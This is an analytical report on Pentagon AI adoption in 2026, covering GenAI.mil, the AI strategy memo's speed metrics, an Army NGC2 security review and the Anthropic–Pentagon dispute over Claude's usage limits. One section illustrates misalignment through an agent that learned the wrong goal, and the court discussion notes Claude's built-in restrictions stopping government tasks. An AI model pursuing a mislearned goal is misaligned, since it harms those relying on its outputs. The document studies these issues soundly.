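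Some of the pressure to use GenAI.mil came from workload. The Pentagon had lost staff through a resignation scheme and the war with Iran had added work, so teams had reason to use the tool even without encouragement. Jacob Glassman, a senior official in the research directorate, said that leaders did encourage employees to use it and that "they're pressurized to use it", according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon uses GenAI.mil to create 100K agents*.

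In Snook's terms this was policy rather than drift, because leaders openly ordered the change. They do not seem to have enforced it on individuals, at least at first. A senior enlisted leader in an Air Force unit told DefenseScoop that he did not feel forced to use the platform and would not use it until someone specified which tasks it was for. An infantry corporal was much more enthusiastic. He had outlined standard operating procedures for his company and had the model expand them, and the result covered points he had not considered. He also warned that people had to proofread and fact-check whatever it produced.

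### A report to Congress in five hours

Michael's best-known example of saving time is writing reports to Congress. The Pentagon sent Congress about 1,400 reports in 2020, up from 500 required reports in 2000, according to *All About GenAI.mil Task Force, the Team Accelerating Pentagon's AI Transformation* (Collins, 2026). In DefenseScoop's *1.5M people use GenAI.mil, Pentagon CTO says*, Michael described an employee who has to report on the same subject every year, and who now loads all the papers into the tool and gets a draft in five hours instead of 200.

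He was speaking as an imagined employee and did not name a report, so this is an illustration, not a measurement. Glassman told a more specific story about a short-staffed team that used GenAI.mil to produce a report in about a week and called it their best in five years. He did not name that report either or say how many hours it took, and the team was judging its own work.

Nobody has published a breakdown of the 200 hours, but staff have to establish what Congress asked for, collect papers from the offices concerned, read them, decide what matters and resolve contradictions. They then write and format the text, check the figures and get the approvals. Michael's employee already has the papers, so the five hours may not include collecting them. The model does the first reading and the writing.

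Suppose collecting took 40 of the 200 hours, reading 60, writing and formatting 60, and checking 40. If software did everything except the checking, the job would still take 40 hours. It could take five hours with the same amount of checking only if checking had been at most 2.5 percent of the original work. Reading 600 pages of source papers at two minutes a page takes 20 hours, so an employee who finishes the job in five has not read them all and is relying on the model's choice of what to include.

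This matters most where the papers disagree. If one office writes that 40 vehicles are ready and another writes 31, a person who reads both will probably call someone to ask. A model may just use the 40, and a reviewer who checks that sentence will find a document that supports it. The Next Web argues that such paperwork carries relatively low risk because a human reviewer can catch a misquoted statistic. That is fair for misquotations but much less convincing for omissions, since the draft contains nothing for the reviewer to check.

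The reports may still be checked adequately. An annual report repeats much of the previous year's, and someone who has written it three times may only need to check what changed. Some of the 200 hours surely went on formatting and chasing colleagues. Michael may also have meant that a first draft took five hours, with the usual reviews still to come. In that case little checking was lost, but the two figures measure different things. The gain is also small for a department of 3 million people. If all 1,400 reports saved 195 hours each, the Pentagon would save 273,000 hours a year, about the work of 130 full-time employees.

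An Army brigade found a better way to separate typing from thinking, by having officers talk through a plan before a model wrote anything. Three officers of the 101st Airborne Division's 3rd Brigade describe the process for the Modern War Institute. Software transcribed the officers' 20-minute discussion, and 30 minutes later a model had turned the transcript into a draft order in the correct format. The officers could recognise a mistake because they remembered what they had said. With the congressional report, the model reads the papers first and the person may never read them.

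The brigade's commander, Colonel Ryan Bell, said that faster drafting left the staff more time for war-gaming, and that battalions had their defensive orders 72 hours ahead and used the time to rehearse. He did not let the models develop courses of action, because they "don't really understand three-dimensional space", according to Breaking Defense's *Army Air Assault brigade found AI tools ill-suited to tactical planning* (2026). This is a commander's account of his own unit's exercise, and the brigade's tools may not have run on GenAI.mil. It is still good evidence in favour of speed, because Bell could say how the brigade used the time it saved. The brigade also used AI to process more than 25,000 battlefield reports in ten days, many of which the staff would probably have left unread without it.

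### Errors, training and what the Pentagon counts

Users of the platform are told to double-check everything, but they may not know how. An official told DefenseScoop that Gemini drew on stored web pages by default and that most users would not know to look for the setting that turns this off. The official called this "catastrophic for accuracy" in work that needs verifiable sources. Google said nearly the opposite, that checking answers against web search "dramatically reduces the risk of AI hallucinations", or statements that a model makes up (DefenseScoop, *DOD initiates large-scale rollout of commercial AI models and emerging agentic tools*, 2025).

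Both could be right, depending on the question. A web search helps a model get the name of a minister or the date of a treaty right, but it can make the answer worse when someone asks about an internal regulation and the web holds only an outdated copy. The older military tools let staff choose which documents the model searched, which suits questions about internal regulations better.

Training came well after the rollout. GenAI.mil launched with a page of online training, but officials and troops told DefenseScoop that the Pentagon had issued no comprehensive guide or formal course. About six months later, Michael said 50,000 people had signed up for training and there was a waiting list. That was about 3 percent of the users he reported, although others may have learned from the online material. When ChatGPT and Grok were added, the Pentagon offered free live and recorded training for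 each, according to Lopez in *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options*.

None of this was compulsory for everyone. In November 2026 the Pentagon made AI a required part of training for its cybersecurity staff, who hold about 240,000 posts (Vincent, 2026, *Pentagon elevates AI as a 'fundamental requirement' for cybersecurity staff training*). In December, a year after Hegseth told everyone to start at once, an official said the department was still creating "very basic" required AI training (Graham, 2026, *Pentagon is developing baseline AI training for personnel*).

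Michael has played down the risk by comparing GenAI.mil to a web browser, which employees can also misuse and has its own rules. The comparison works for misuse, but a rule about what employees may look up doesn't help them notice a false sentence in a well-written draft.

The Pentagon has published many figures on the platform's use, including the numbers of users, prompts and uploaded documents. The War Department's February 2026 press release, *GenAI.mil's Rapid Expansion Continues With OpenAI Partnership*, cites 100 percent uptime as evidence of "proven reliability", but uptime only measures whether the site was working. The Pentagon had not disclosed error rates, accuracy figures or any internal assessment of output quality when The Next Web reported on the platform's growth in mid-2026.

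Glassman told DefenseScoop that there won't necessarily be "cold, hard metrics" for the efficiency gains, any more than there were when offices replaced typewriters with Microsoft Word. Efficiency is indeed hard to measure in office work, but accuracy is easier. An auditor could trace every figure to its source in 200 finished reports written with the tool and 200 that staff wrote without it. James Purtilo, a computer scientist, told ClearanceJobs that failing to study the rollout's effects in detail would be a missed opportunity (*Pentagon's New Gemini-Powered AI Tool Rolls Out of the Gate*, 2025).

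The Congressional Research Service, which writes briefings for members of Congress, has shown that such counting is possible. It tested language models on bill summaries and found that they met its accuracy standards about 3 percent of the time, according to Govly's (2026) summary of a June 2026 hearing. The figure is a poor guide to GenAI.mil's error rate, because the service's standards are probably strict and the models may have been older. NASA's engineers, in Vaughan's account, at least recorded the erosion they decided to accept. Without a similar record for GenAI.mil, the public cannot tell whether its users are growing more careless or the models are making fewer mistakes.

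### Agents

In March 2026 Google added Agent Designer, a tool that lets staff build AI agents for unclassified work by describing a task in ordinary language, according to Kelly (2026), a Google vice president. An AI agent carries out a task in several steps with little prompting. For example, it might collect the week's emails about a contract, pull out the deadlines and draft a reminder to each supplier. Staff built more than 100,000 agents in under five weeks.

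By May the platform had recorded 870,000 agent sessions, or fewer than nine per agent, so people probably built many agents, tried them a few times and stopped using them. Even so, there are so many agents that individual review is implausible. An official who spent ten minutes on each of 100,000 agents would need about eight working years.

Most agents seem to do office work, such as listing action items from a meeting, but some are closer to operations. The Next Web reports that agents also draft after-action reports, analyse operational data and review images. A Pentagon task force has put technical experts and agents into the 82nd Airborne Division and the 18th Airborne Corps, which was the leading early user of the Maven Smart System. Collins reports that the aim was to cut workflows from days to minutes. An agent that tidies up an after-action report is an office aid, but it becomes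 decision support if a staff uses its analysis to decide how to run the next operation, even though it still runs on the unclassified network.

Officials intended the platform to spread in this way. At the launch, Michael named three kinds of use: organisational, intelligence and warfighting. By mid-2026 he was describing GenAI.mil's users as "the average employee" rather than troops in Central Command, but he also said simple uses would grow into more sophisticated ones.

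### Deciding what is secret

In October 2026 Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered a pilot that will use AI to help manage classification, the process of deciding what information is secret and how secret it is. Lawrence (2026), in *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information*, reports that a small deployment is due within six months. The software, called the Automated Classification Management Environment, comes from the Air Force and is separate from GenAI.mil. The Pentagon did not immediately say which models it would use.

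If the pilot succeeds, Feinberg wants the system to become the "single, digital authoritative reference" for the department's original classification decisions. In such a decision, an official determines for the first time that a piece of information needs protection. Traditionally, only specially designated officials, of whom there are hundreds, could make these decisions. Feinberg's phrase could describe a system that stores the officials' decisions and helps staff apply them consistently, or a very different one that makes the decisions itself or proposes them so quickly that officials mostly agree.

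Automated labelling should be compared with the way people label documents now, which is poor. The Air Force has described outdated guidance, high error rates, frequent over-classification and a backlog of about 140 million paper pages. Josh Wallin, who studies AI at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, told Lawrence that automation could reduce mislabelling, and that most information isn't sensitive enough for a mistake to matter much. He also worried that software could make errors faster without anyone catching them, and that an adversary could piece together a secret from several harmless-looking documents. At an error rate of 1 percent, software that processed the whole backlog would mislabel about 1.4 million pages.

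Mistakes in classifying documents can affect military operations, even though the work is done at a desk. An adversary may read a plan that software classifies too low, and an ally may not get a warning in time if the software classifies it too high.

### The same models on classified networks

By May 2026 the Pentagon had signed agreements with several large technology companies to put their models on classified networks. The Next Web counts seven companies, including Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI, while *Pentagon AI platform reaches 1.3M users and hundreds of thousands of agents* (2026) lists eight. SOAA's *Despite Early Missteps, GenAI.mil Could Be a Force Multiplier* notes that the Pentagon included GenAI.mil's user numbers in its announcement about classified AI. Popularity on the unclassified network is decent evidence that staff want the models, but not that the models are accurate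 enough for intelligence work.

An agreement also does not mean that a model is already running, because each network needs its own security approval. In September Mazol still described the spread to the secret and top-secret networks, and to the most tightly restricted programmes, as a future step for the Pentagon. Stanley told the same conference that AI "is getting put into everything" and that this scared him, mainly because the department might run short of computing power.

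In April, more than 580 Google employees asked their chief executive to refuse classified work for the Pentagon. They argued that Google cannot monitor how people use its models on networks with no outside connection. The supplier also promises to keep users' data separate on the unclassified platform, but that platform gets more outside scrutiny because staff can tell reporters what they typed and what came back, which they mostly can't do on a secret network.

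Classified networks carry some ordinary administration, so a model there may still be used partly for leave rosters and meeting notes. They also carry intelligence reports and war plans, and summarising 300 of those reports is decision support even if the user asks for it in the same chat window. Michael has said that specialists still draw up target lists "independent of AI", but that AI could recommend when to strike by comparing the weather with the positions of American and allied forces. His claim about target lists is hard to reconcile with Maven, whose users can select targets from objects that its software has detected. Advice on timing also affects civilians, because the number of people in a building may be very different at noon and at midnight.

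## The 2026 US military AI strategy: speed as a measured goal

On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War* (Department of War, 2026), a six-page memo ordering the whole department to become an "AI-first" fighting force. Maven's team had already cut corners to move quickly, and Hegseth had told staff to start using GenAI.mil at once. The memo added a requirement that officials measure speed, report it every month and base funding partly on the results.

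Hegseth named seven "pace-setting projects" to show how this would work.

| Area | Project | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Warfighting | Swarm Forge | Combat units and companies test new ways of fighting with and against AI |
| Warfighting | Agent Network | AI agents help to run battles, from campaign planning to strikes |
| Warfighting | Ender's Foundry | Faster simulation of fights against AI-equipped enemies |
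| Intelligence | Open Arsenal | Intelligence on enemy technology leads to new weapons "in hours not years" |
| Intelligence | Project Grant | Deterrence through "dynamic pressure", a phrase the memo leaves unexplained |
| Office work | GenAI.mil | Commercial models for all staff, at every classification level |
| Office work | Enterprise Agents | A standard way to build agents for office tasks |

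Each project has a single leader, who reports monthly to the deputy secretary and to Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer. The intended users had to give a first demonstration within six months, by 9 July. Every service, combatant command and defence agency also had to pick at least three projects of its own to follow these.

### What the memo rewards

The Pentagon's AI office, the CDAO, must set metrics for "deployment velocity" and "operational cycle-time". Hegseth did not define these terms, but the first presumably covers how fast a tool reaches its users and the second how fast they finish a task with it. Lopez's *War Department 'SWAT Team' Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development* reports that he said in a speech three days later that these metrics would become benchmarks for programmes across the department. Neither metric counts wrong answers, so a project leader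 with such a target does better by releasing a flawed tool in March than by fixing it until May.

The CDAO must also measure usage and "mission impact", and decisions about what to fund or drop will rest "principally" on these numbers. Mission impact is much harder to measure than usage, because someone has to work out what would have happened without the tool. Usage will therefore probably carry more weight in these decisions, which gives an office that fears for its budget a reason to make its tool compulsory. Abou-Elias and Hartung, two critics at the Quincy Institute, argue in *The Pentagon's AI Surge is a Reckless, Unviable Defense Strategy* that the strategy measures success by the rate of adoption and not by reliability or performance. This is slightly unfair, since an honest measure of mission impact would include performance, but the memo doesn't require anyone to report an error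 rate.

Hegseth also wanted the newest models in use within 30 days of their public release, and made this a "primary procurement criterion". A supplier that spent 40 days after release testing its model on military tasks would miss the deadline, even if the model were as good as one a competitor handed over in a week. The law firm Holland & Knight's guide for contractors, *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda*, predicts that the Pentagon may choose suppliers partly by how often they update. Quick updates are useful because new models often correct the faults of old ones. But the rule does not measure whether a new model is better at a particular unit's work, and a staff that has spent three months learning where one model goes wrong has to start learning again with the next.

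The Barrier Removal Board meets monthly under Michael and can waive "non-statutory requirements", which are the department's own rules rather than law. The memo's list of "blockers" includes authorities to operate, testing and certification, contracting, hiring and limits on data sharing. A programme manager can save months by persuading the board to grant a waiver. Testers have a reason to ask for less testing, because they may have to defend any further trial to senior officials.

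Some waivers are surely right, because some delays, such as waiting for access to a portal, protect nobody. But the memo does not require the board to publish its waivers, record what each skipped check would have covered, or find out later whether the systems that skipped checks failed more often. Without such records, nobody could trace the board's decisions as Vaughan traced NASA's.

The memo lets the CDAO order the release of any departmental data to cleared users with a valid purpose. An office that refuses a CDAO request must justify the refusal to Michael within seven days, but releasing data requires no justification. Difficulty sharing data is a real problem, as the copying by hand before Maven showed. However, the rule does not require offices to check that the data are current, so an office can release an outdated list of buildings as easily as a new one.

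Finally, the Pentagon's director of cost assessment reviews the budget of any exercise that does not "meaningfully incorporate" AI and autonomous systems. This gives commanders a budget reason to add AI even to exercises where it doesn't help, and not to spend a week practising with paper maps in case an enemy jams the network. Fewer exercises without AI also means fewer chances to compare staffs that have the tools with staffs that don't, which the department would need to do to establish mission impact.

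### What "imperfect alignment" seems to mean

Most of these rules require officials to explain a decision to wait, but not a decision to go ahead. Hegseth's reason was that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment."

He did not define alignment. In AI research it means getting a system to pursue the objectives that people intend, and CNAS's *Off Target* (2026), a working paper from a Washington think tank, takes him to mean this. Elsewhere in the memo, though, he uses "aligned" and "aligns" for policies that agree with each other, so he may have meant that staff should not wait until every office and rule agrees. He may also have been thinking of suppliers' values, because he bans models with "ideological 'tuning'" and wants none whose usage policies limit lawful military work. The technical meaning is the most likely because the phrase is standard in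 AI, but the context does not rule out the other two.

If he did mean it technically, he accepted a risk that differs from ordinary unreliability. CNAS describes an agent that researchers trained to reach a coin at the right-hand end of every level of a game. The agent had learned to go right instead, but nobody could tell until the coin was moved. Similarly, targeting software trained on images in which rocket launchers always stand beside one kind of truck might learn to find the truck. It would do well in tests on similar images but mistake an aid agency's trucks of the same model for launchers. A sharper camera would make this worse, because the software would find more of the trucks.

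Hegseth's new definition of responsible AI does not clearly cover this problem. In his speech, he defined it as "objectively truthful" AI that the department uses securely and within the law. The truck-finding software learned the wrong task without making a false statement in the ordinary sense. Mark Dalton of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, asked what objectivity could mean when a model assesses an adversary's intentions or recommends which targets to hit first, according to the institute's *Tech leader*.

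The sentence also compares two quantities, and Hegseth estimated neither. The claim could easily be true of a tool that summarises travel rules but false of one that ranks targets. It's also the wrong comparison for most decisions. An official deciding whether to test for another month needs to know what harm the delay would do and what faults the testing would catch, and can't work out either from the total risk of being slow.

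### Why speed might be worth the risk

Elissa Slotkin, the senior Democrat on a Senate defence subcommittee, said in May 2026 that China was about 6 to 12 months behind the United States in AI (Senate Armed Services Committee, *To Receive Testimony on the Science and Technology Priorities*, 2026). CNAS reports that China's armed forces have been looking to integrate language models across their command and intelligence systems.

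Slow adoption can easily erase a lead of this size. Suppose American companies are nine months ahead, but the Pentagon takes 18 months to put a new model into service and China's military takes six. Chinese officers would then get an equally good model three months before American ones. The American figure is plausible, since some of the security approvals in Carroll's evidence took longer. If the adoption gap is anything like this, the 30-day rule helps American forces more than modestly better models would. The Chinese figure is the weak point, because I made it up for the example. A military that is looking to integrate a model may not be using it yet, and there is little public evidence on how fast Chinese units adopt models.

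Slow procurement does harm even without a race. Joni Ernst, who chaired the May hearing, said that in Ukraine the time from innovation to battlefield use had shrunk "from months to minutes". This can't be true of whole weapons, but it is plausible for a software change to a drone. If an enemy changes its jamming every week, a drone whose software takes a year to certify may be useless on arrival. At a Senate Armed Services Committee hearing on cybersecurity, one speaker called the gap between the speed of software and the speed of certification a "strategic liability". In its report card on defence innovation, the Reagan Foundation (2026) similarly blames poor coordination, funding and procurement for holding the United States back while China outproduces it. Even critics of the strategy accept part of this. Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, describe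 the barriers the Pentagon removed as "long overdue for removal".

Michael told the May hearing that American service members would "pay the price in combat" if the country lost its technological advantage. Army Secretary Dan Driscoll said in the U.S. Army's *Army leaders* that the biggest risk was "not moving fast enough". The best argument for a strong push may be that people notice deaths caused by a new tool more than deaths caused by its delay. When a new tool contributes to killing the wrong person, there may be an investigation and an official who signed the approval. When a soldier dies because a useful tool was waiting for approval, perhaps nobody ever connects the two. Officials who want to avoid blame will then be too slow, and pressure for speed could correct that bias.

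### What the critics dispute

Kane and Chaudhry argue that the Pentagon removed barriers to AI without building the capacity to test the systems it let in, though they do not want it to slow down in general. On 1 May 2026 it went from one AI supplier on its most highly classified networks to eight, without a matching increase in evaluation staff, facilities or lawyers. A presidential memorandum in June made assurance, meaning that AI is reliable, controllable and follows the law, one of its four pillars. According to Kane and Chaudhry, the memorandum named no office to provide this assurance and directed no funding to it, while again calling for new models within a month.

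They also argue that the 30-day rule can defeat its own purpose, because operators learn to distrust a model when nobody has documented how it fails, and then work around it, much as Maven's first users in Somalia disconnected it. Kane and Chaudhry also cite a 2025 test called HalluLens, in which leading models made up answers to between 27 and 85 percent of short factual questions. Because of the test's age, its results are a poor guide to the models the Pentagon buys now. Performance probably still varies widely between tasks and models, which is a good reason to test each new model on the job it will do.

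Annett and Giordano, both of the National Defense University, accept in *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power* (2026) that competition with rivals pushes American forces to adopt AI faster. They warn that the same pressure can make an institution less willing to evaluate, debate and change course.

Abou-Elias and Hartung point to the 1991 Gulf War, after which the Pentagon and its contractors claimed that laser-guided weapons could destroy one target with one bomb. Congress's auditors found that aircraft had dropped an average of 11 tons of guided and 44 tons of unguided munitions on each target they destroyed. This is good evidence that someone independent should check such claims after the event. Their larger point, that new technology did not win the wars in Vietnam, Iraq or Afghanistan, matters less here because a tool can save lives in a war that a country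 loses for other reasons.

Much of this disagreement is empirical, and the Pentagon could settle some of it from its own records:

- How many serious faults do testers find after day 30? If they find nearly all of them in the first 20 days, the deadline costs little.
- Do systems with a waiver fail more often than similar systems without one?
- How many deaths can investigators trace to late software, and how many to faulty software? Patriot missile batteries shot down a British and an American aircraft in 2003, killing three, according to CNAS.
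- How long do Chinese units take to put a new model to use?

Experiments cannot settle how much risk to foreign civilians is acceptable to protect American soldiers. The Belfer Center's *Debating the U.S. National AI Strategy* summarises a debate in which both teams agreed that the United States needs to develop AI quickly. One team argued that falling behind was the most dangerous risk, so an imperfect strategy now was better than a perfect one later. The other worried that a race for a decisive advantage would lead to escalation. An experiment could in principle test whether it would, but no one can run one safely.

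### What a security review found in an Army prototype

The Army's Next Generation Command and Control system, or NGC2, shows why one of the "blockers" exists. It links soldiers, sensors, vehicles and commanders through shared software and data. The defence company Anduril won a $100 million contract to build a prototype with Palantir, Microsoft and others, and said it had a version working in a field test eight weeks later.

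On 5 September 2025 Gabriele Chiulli, the Army technology official responsible for authorising the prototype, wrote in an internal memo that the Army should treat it as "very high risk". Breaking Defense first reported the memo, which Reuters also saw. "We cannot control who sees what, we cannot see what users are doing," Chiulli wrote (Reuters, in BNN Bloomberg's *Anduril and Palantir battlefield communication system 'very high risk'*, 2025). Any authorised user could open every application and all the data, whatever their clearance, and the system did not log what they did. It also hosted outside companies' applications that the Army had not assessed. One had 25 high-severity flaws in its code, and three others each had more than 200 vulnerabilities still to be assessed.

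These are basic faults. Someone who stole one working login could have read secret plans from any unit on the system, and the Army would have had no record of what they opened. Chiulli partly blamed a "rush to get capabilities into the system without actual oversight" (quoted in Collins, 2025, *Army Discovers, Immediately Resolves NGC2 Cybersecurity Risks*).

Anduril called the memo "an outdated snapshot" and said it had already dealt with the concerns during normal development. Leonel Garciga, the Army's chief information officer and Chiulli's supervisor, said the review had helped the Army and the supplier sort and reduce the vulnerabilities. Neither said Chiulli had been wrong, so the findings were very probably accurate on the day of the memo. Palantir replied that nobody had found vulnerabilities in its own platform. That can also be true, because the memo's complaints covered other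 companies' applications and access controls across the whole system.

By August 2026 the Army was describing a much stricter process. In Axios' *How the Army is securing its AI battlefield future* (2026), officials said that every application goes through code scans, a risk assessment and a technical review before it enters the system, and that security teams keep scanning it afterwards. In a recent test, monitoring tools detected unusual behaviour in one application and isolated it automatically. This process addresses the complaint about unassessed applications fairly well. The officials did not say whether a user's access now depends on clearance, or whether the system logs what each user opens. They also said that security had shaped the platform from the beginning, which is hard to reconcile with Chiulli's memo.

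Supporters of speed can reasonably cite this case too. The Army had a working prototype within weeks, found its faults early and says it began fixing them in under a month. Anduril also reported that howitzer crews using the new system fired "in seconds" while crews on the old one struggled with delays, although a supplier's account of its own product is weak evidence. But the faults were found because it was an official's job to look for them. If a programme had persuaded the Barrier Removal Board to waive that review, it would have saved a few weeks but left the open access in place. Major General Patrick Ellis, whose division tested NGC2, argued for checking software as it arrives, because scanning everything at the end "would take forever". This keeps the check and removes most of the wait, so it seems clearly better than a waiver.

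Hegseth's exercise rule ties money to the presence of AI, but Congress considered tying it to performance. The Washington Times (2025) reported in December that a draft of the annual defence bill would hold back half of NGC2's development money until there was enough proof that the system worked.

About 10,000 soldiers took NGC2 to the Mojave Desert in July 2026. DefenseScoop's *'Ready, but not done'* (2026) reports that many found the live tracking of friendly forces useful, but that equipment overheated, connections dropped, and some soldiers cooled their antennas with T-shirts soaked in iced water. Axios reported that others kept whiteboard maps as a backup. The Army had chosen Anduril in June to lead the system's shared data layer, under a ten-year contract worth up to $20 billion. It now plans to send core parts of NGC2 to more units and has requested nearly $4 billion for the next fiscal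 year.

### Results by late 2026

GenAI.mil has the most impressive numbers of the seven projects, but those numbers are weak evidence for what the strategy achieved, because GenAI.mil opened a month before Hegseth signed the memo. The warfighting projects have fewer public results. DefenseScoop (2026) reported in March that the Pentagon had asked companies to bid for Swarm Forge and planned to test their drone swarms at an event in June. At the start of June, the CDAO picked 25 companies for an event called Crucible 2, according to *DOW CDAO Selects 25 Companies for Crucible 2 Swarm Forge Initiative* (Jamison, 2026).

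On 25 June the Pentagon unveiled Agent Network. In *Pentagon Launches 'Agent Network' to Advance AI-Enabled Battle Management*, Edwards (2026) describes agents that continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and turn what they find into options for commanders within seconds. This is decision support, and the announcement concerned how fast the options appear, not how long a commander considers them.

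Kane and Chaudhry wrote in August that the Pentagon had missed its July deadline for first demonstrations and had made no statement about the projects' status. The June announcements don't contradict this, because they covered the choice of companies and the unveiling of a system, while the memo called for demonstrations by the intended users. Under the memo, progress reports go to the deputy secretary and not to the public, so some demonstrations may have taken place without being announced.

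Even office software was hard to deliver at the promised pace. Hegseth said in his January speech that xAI's Grok would join GenAI.mil later that month, but most staff probably had to wait until the end of August for it.

Michael (2026) told Congress in *Science and Technology Posture* that a full operations order for an Army corps usually took six to nine months and ran to more than 2,000 pages. With GenAI.mil, nine writers in the 18th Airborne Corps produced one for an exercise in six weeks. If it was equally long, each writer had to handle seven or eight pages per working day. That pace is slow enough to check every line carefully, unlike the pace of the five-hour report to Congress. Michael did not say whether anyone compared the order's quality with that of earlier ones.

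Some approval rules also changed. In April the Army was close to getting permission for a service-wide policy on continuous authority to operate, according to Federal News Network's *DoD Modernization Exchange 2026* (2026). Under this approach, officials approve how a team builds and monitors its software, so each new version does not need its own approval. Department-wide guidance on "Accelerated Mission Software" took effect on 8 September. It sets procedures for software that developers write with AI, according to Harper's *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development* (2026).

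The office that the Pentagon chose in 2022 to oversee responsible use of AI had filled three of its ten positions by February 2026, according to an audit covered in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026). The strategy was a month old then, so it probably did not cause the vacancies. But Hegseth's deadlines were already running, and three people can examine only a small share of what the seven projects and later ones produce.

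## Claude on classified networks: what happens when a routine tool has to be removed

Anthropic's language model Claude was running inside Maven in February 2026, when Anthropic refused to let the military use it for every lawful purpose and President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using it. US forces used Claude against Iran within hours of that order, and more than six months later the Pentagon had still not finished removing it.

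### How Claude became part of classified work

American intelligence and defence agencies began using Claude in 2024. That November, Palantir announced a partnership to bring the model to classified networks through the same product that adds language models to Maven. CSIS describes Anthropic as the first leading AI company to put its models on classified networks. A defence agency cleared Anthropic to support top-secret projects after 18 months of vetting. In July 2025, the Pentagon's AI office awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

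Throughout this time, Anthropic's usage policy for the Pentagon prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which software picks a target and attacks it without a person's approval. It allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations. The Pentagon vetted the company and expanded its work with these limits in place.

News reports connect Claude to the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January 2026, and to the strikes on Iran. *Claude AI Helped Bomb Iran. But How Exactly?* (Olson, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that Central Command used Claude for "intelligence assessments, target identification and simulating battle scenarios". "Target identification" could mean summarising reports about a known missile site or proposing sites that nobody had listed. So the reports describe Claude's use in the targeting cycle,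 but don't establish how much any strike depended on it.

### The dispute over "any lawful use"

The disagreement began in autumn 2025, when the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed adding Claude to GenAI.mil. The Pentagon wanted a contract term allowing any lawful use of the model, even if Anthropic's policy prohibited it. Hegseth's January strategy memo then required this wording in all the department's AI contracts. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous weapons. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, exchanged draft language with Emil Michael by email for three months.

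Amodei defended the limit on autonomous weapons by arguing that Claude was not reliable enough for them, given the harm a mistake could do. On surveillance, he argued that AI makes things possible that existing law was not written to address. For example, an agency might lawfully hold people's location records, purchases and public posts. An analyst might need a week to combine one person's records into a picture of their life, but a model could do it for everyone in a city.

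The Pentagon objected mainly to a supplier having control over its decisions. Hegseth told Amodei on 24 February that his concerns were "understandable", but that other suppliers would never hold a veto over the department. The Pentagon has said it does not intend to use Claude for either purpose, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*. If so, the two sides were arguing over control of future decisions, not a planned use.

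Michael had a more practical complaint. He said Anthropic's leaders had told him in December that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its limits. A commander under missile attack can't wait for an executive's approval, though Anthropic may have meant the arrangement as flexibility.

He also cited an Anthropic executive who had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in an operation abroad. Media reports in the court record identify the contractor as Palantir and the operation as Maduro's capture, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Michael wrote that the episode raised doubts about whether Anthropic would disable its software. Anthropic suggested it was a misunderstanding, and Amodei had told the Pentagon before the break that he did not object to that use.

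Hegseth gave Anthropic until 27 February to accept the term. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label that lets the Pentagon exclude a supplier whose product someone might tamper with. Or he might use the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to supply Claude without the limits.

Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next day Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced that no military contractor could do business with Anthropic, even business unrelated to the military. He signed the formal designation on 3 March. The following morning Michael sent Amodei new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here." The Pentagon's chief information officer then ordered the whole department to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

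### Two laws and two courts

Hegseth relied on two laws, and Anthropic challenged him in two courts. The outcomes differed in large part because the laws are worded differently. A 2010 law covers the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a national security system, while a 2018 law covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product to deny its function.

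In California, Judge Rita Lin suspended the government's measures on 26 March. On 27 August she ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims, under the 2010 law and the Constitution. By then the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque. It also had not rebutted Anthropic's evidence that the company cannot access, change or switch off a model once the customer has installed it.

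Lin concluded that the government had punished Anthropic for criticising it in public. She thought a real fear of sabotage was hard to reconcile with the threat to compel Anthropic's services, the "very close" email, or the government's continuing talks with the company about its newer model, Mythos. She also wrote that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier.

The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington that hears cases under the 2018 law, declined in April to pause the designation. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed a limited financial risk to one company against interfering with military procurement in wartime. On 25 September the court upheld the designation by two votes to one.

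The majority opinion in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) stressed that Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude and that these had stopped government users' tasks more than once. It accepted that Anthropic's intentions were good, but held that the law does not require a bad motive. Anthropic's lack of a remote switch did not settle the matter, because the Pentagon would need new versions of Claude and Anthropic would train each of them.

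Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that verbs such as "sabotage" showed that Congress meant deceptive, subversive acts and not a contractor's open enforcement of its terms. In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) also criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own words point to a different kind of threat.

The majority was right about new versions, but its point applies to every supplier. At the May hearing, Judge Neomi Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*, and OpenAI's and Google's models are black boxes too. Anthropic differed from other suppliers by openly refusing to sign. The phrase "otherwise manipulate" may be broad enough to cover that refusal, but most people wouldn't call it tampering.

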